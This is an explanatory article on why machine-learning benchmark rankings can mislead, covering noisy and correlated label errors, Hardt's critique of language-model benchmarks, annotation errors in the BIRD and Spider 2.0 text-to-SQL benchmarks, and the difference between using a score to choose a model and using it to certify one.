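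Benchmark builders often collect several labels for each item and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt (2024) concluded that if the aim is only to find the better of two classifiers, it is best to use a fixed labeling budget to collect one label each for more items, even though more of the final labels will be wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accordingly treats noisy labels as no obstacle to reliable benchmarking.

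### Hardt's criticisms of current benchmarks

Hardt doesn't extend this defence to today's tests of language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable. His essay gives three reasons why rankings are now less reliable.

First, evaluators no longer know what a model has trained on. In the ImageNet years, everyone used the same training pictures. A language model trains on much of the internet, and a weak model that has trained on many questions like those in the test can outscore a better one that hasn't. Hardt proposes training every model further on the same task material before testing it.

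Language models also do many tasks, so benchmark builders combine the results into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election, where no way of combining votes is perfect, and points out that adding weak models can change the order of the best ones. Suppose two models are ranked by their average place on three tasks, and model X beats model Y on the first two but loses on the third. X averages 1.33 and Y averages 1.67, so X wins. If two weak models are added that take the last two places on the first two tasks but place between Y and X on the third, X drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2. Y still averages 1.67, so it now wins, though neither model's performance changed.

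His last reason is that models are starting to outperform the people who check them, so evaluators use models as judges instead. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's errors helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

Replacing fixed tests doesn't automatically solve these problems. Some researchers have proposed benchmarks that keep adding items that current models get wrong, but Hardt's group proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

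### How wrong labels reverse a ranking

The calculation above assumed that label errors are unrelated to the models' errors. Suppose instead that they can be related. Say 100 items include 10 with wrong labels, and model A is right on 90% of the correctly labeled items and model B on 88%. If neither model reproduces any of the wrong labels, A scores 81 and B scores 79.2. If B has learned to reproduce two of them, it scores 81.2 and overtakes A. If it has learned to reproduce half of them, it scores 84.2.

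B's five extra points are false passes, because its wrong answers matched wrong labels. If A is as accurate on the mislabelled items as on the others, it is correct on 90 of the 100. B can be correct on at most 84.2, since it got those five items wrong. B therefore scores about three points higher than A, although it is correct on nearly six fewer items.

More generally, let $w$ be the share of wrong labels, $a$ a model's accuracy on the sound items and $r$ the share of wrong labels it reproduces. Its score is $(1-w)\,a + w\,r$, so A stays ahead of B as long as

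$$(1-w)\,(a_A - a_B) > w\,(r_B - r_A)$$

The difference $r_B - r_A$ can't be more than 1. A lead on the sound items is therefore safe, whatever the models have learned, if it is larger than $w/(1-w)$:

| Wrong labels | Lead that is always safe |
|---|---|
| 6% | more than 6.4 points |
| 10% | more than 11.1 points |
| 30% | more than 42.9 points |
| 50% | none |

This is the worst case, and real models rarely differ so much in how many wrong labels they reproduce. Still, this case helps explain why ImageNet could reliably separate AlexNet from PNASNet and why it is a poor guide to which of two leading models is better. The 30% row roughly matches the share of broken tasks that OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro.

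A model can reproduce the wrong labels in a test set it has never seen. If the same people labelled the training and test sets by the same procedure, they probably made the same kinds of mistake in both, and a model that learns from the training set will repeat them on the test set.

### Wrong answers in database tests

Something similar has happened in text-to-SQL, where a system turns a question in ordinary English into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The metric, execution accuracy, compares the results of the system's query with those of a stored human query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked the stored queries in two leading benchmarks. An AI reviewer found suspicious items, and human experts made the final decisions.

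They found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in a subset of the first benchmark, BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in the second, Spider 2.0-Snow. Some of the mistakes are easy to understand:

- A question asked about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the stored query also counted kindergarten.
- A question asked for the weather near a point in the Persian Gulf. The stored query swapped latitude and longitude, which moves the point to north-western Ukraine.
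- Racing drivers who finished a lap behind the winner counted as not having finished.

The error rates include items with ambiguous questions. There were 78 of these among the faulty BIRD items, and some had other faults too. So a rate of 52.8% doesn't mean that over half the stored queries were wrong.

To see what the errors did to the ranking, Jin and colleagues took 100 random items from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 publicly available systems on both versions. The places of some systems changed a great deal:

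| System | Place with original items | Place with corrected items |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

After the corrections, CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. Two of the items show how this can happen. Both asked for a count, but the annotator had left the keyword `DISTINCT` out of the stored query, so it counted some entries more than once. The metric had therefore given a false fail to CHESS, which included the keyword, and a false pass to SFT CodeS-15B, which made the same mistake as the annotator.

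The data in the database could also hide errors in a query. One question asked for the slowest lap time, but the stored query sorted the times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00". No time in the original data exposed the mistake, so Jin and colleagues added a lap of 11 minutes to make a query with this fault fail. They had to change the data for six items in all. These changes expose faulty queries much as stronger tests expose faulty software patches.

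The small sample size of 100 items probably doesn't explain why the order of the systems changed. On the original items, the order in the sample closely matched the order on the full set of 1,534, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rank correlation between the original and corrected versions of the sample was only 0.32, though with 16 systems the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

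Jin and colleagues also rewrote 19 of the questions and 17 of the accompanying notes, so the corrected test differed from the original in more than its answers. They revised items for up to three rounds to reach agreement with the AI reviewer, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model. This may have favoured systems that interpret questions the way o3 does. The study is strong evidence that BIRD's ranking was unreliable, but the new ranking isn't necessarily correct.

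A reversal in ranking is more likely on BIRD than on ImageNet. About half of BIRD's sampled items needed correction, whereas at least 6% of ImageNet labels were wrong. The BIRD systems also had closer scores. Only six points separated CHESS, in seventh place, from SFT CodeS-15B, further down, while accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 21% to 83%. On the medical and general image benchmarks, too, discarding the questions that models could answer without the image mostly changed the order of models with similar scores.

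Reference answers can be just as poor in tests of structured output, where a model reads a document and fills in a fixed form. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, describe "major errors" in the reference answers of every such dataset they studied, and consider the problem far worse than in other benchmarks. In one set of financial documents, the annotators put places inconsistently under "location" or "geopolitical entity", so a model could lose a point for a sensible choice, as with ImageNet's sunglasses. Goh and Mueller merged the two fields in their corrected version.

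They have a commercial interest in the finding because they work for Cleanlab, whose error-detection product the paper promotes. Faulty references alone also don't show that a ranking is wrong. If an ambiguous form lowers every model's score by the same number of points, the order stays the same. Spider 2.0-Snow has seven questions with this kind of ambiguity. A system gets no credit on them unless it strips out certain quotation marks, a requirement the questions don't mention.

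### Choosing a model and clearing one for use

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a score. A developer choosing between two designs needs a compass, a score that only has to show which design is better. Someone deciding whether a system is ready for patients or the public needs a certificate, a score whose level is meaningful in itself. Koyejo argues that defenders of benchmarks usually have the first use in mind and critics the second, so both can be right.

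PNASNet was among the three best models on both ImageNet test sets, but its accuracy was 82.9% on the original pictures and 72.2% on the new ones. A buyer who required 80% accuracy would have accepted it based on the first test and rejected it based on the second. Neither score establishes how accurate the model would be on the buyer's own pictures, which may be easier or harder than those in both tests.

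Many decisions require more than a ranking of the models. A company deciding whether a better model is worth twice the price has to know how much better it is, and wrong labels can shrink or exaggerate the difference. If the company could instead keep the staff who now do the work, it also needs the model's error rate, because even the best model may make more mistakes than they do. A ranking is enough mainly when somebody will use one of the models anyway, the models cost about the same, and the test resembles the work. Even then, the lead should be larger than label errors and sample size could explain.

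Who a mistake harms also depends on who relies on the score. A developer who follows a misleading ranking usually wastes a training run and can try again. If a regulator clears a system because of an inflated score, the mistake harms users who had no say in the test. A company can run a small pilot before it commits, but a regulator often has to decide before the system is in use, and developers will tune their models to whatever score the regulator requires.
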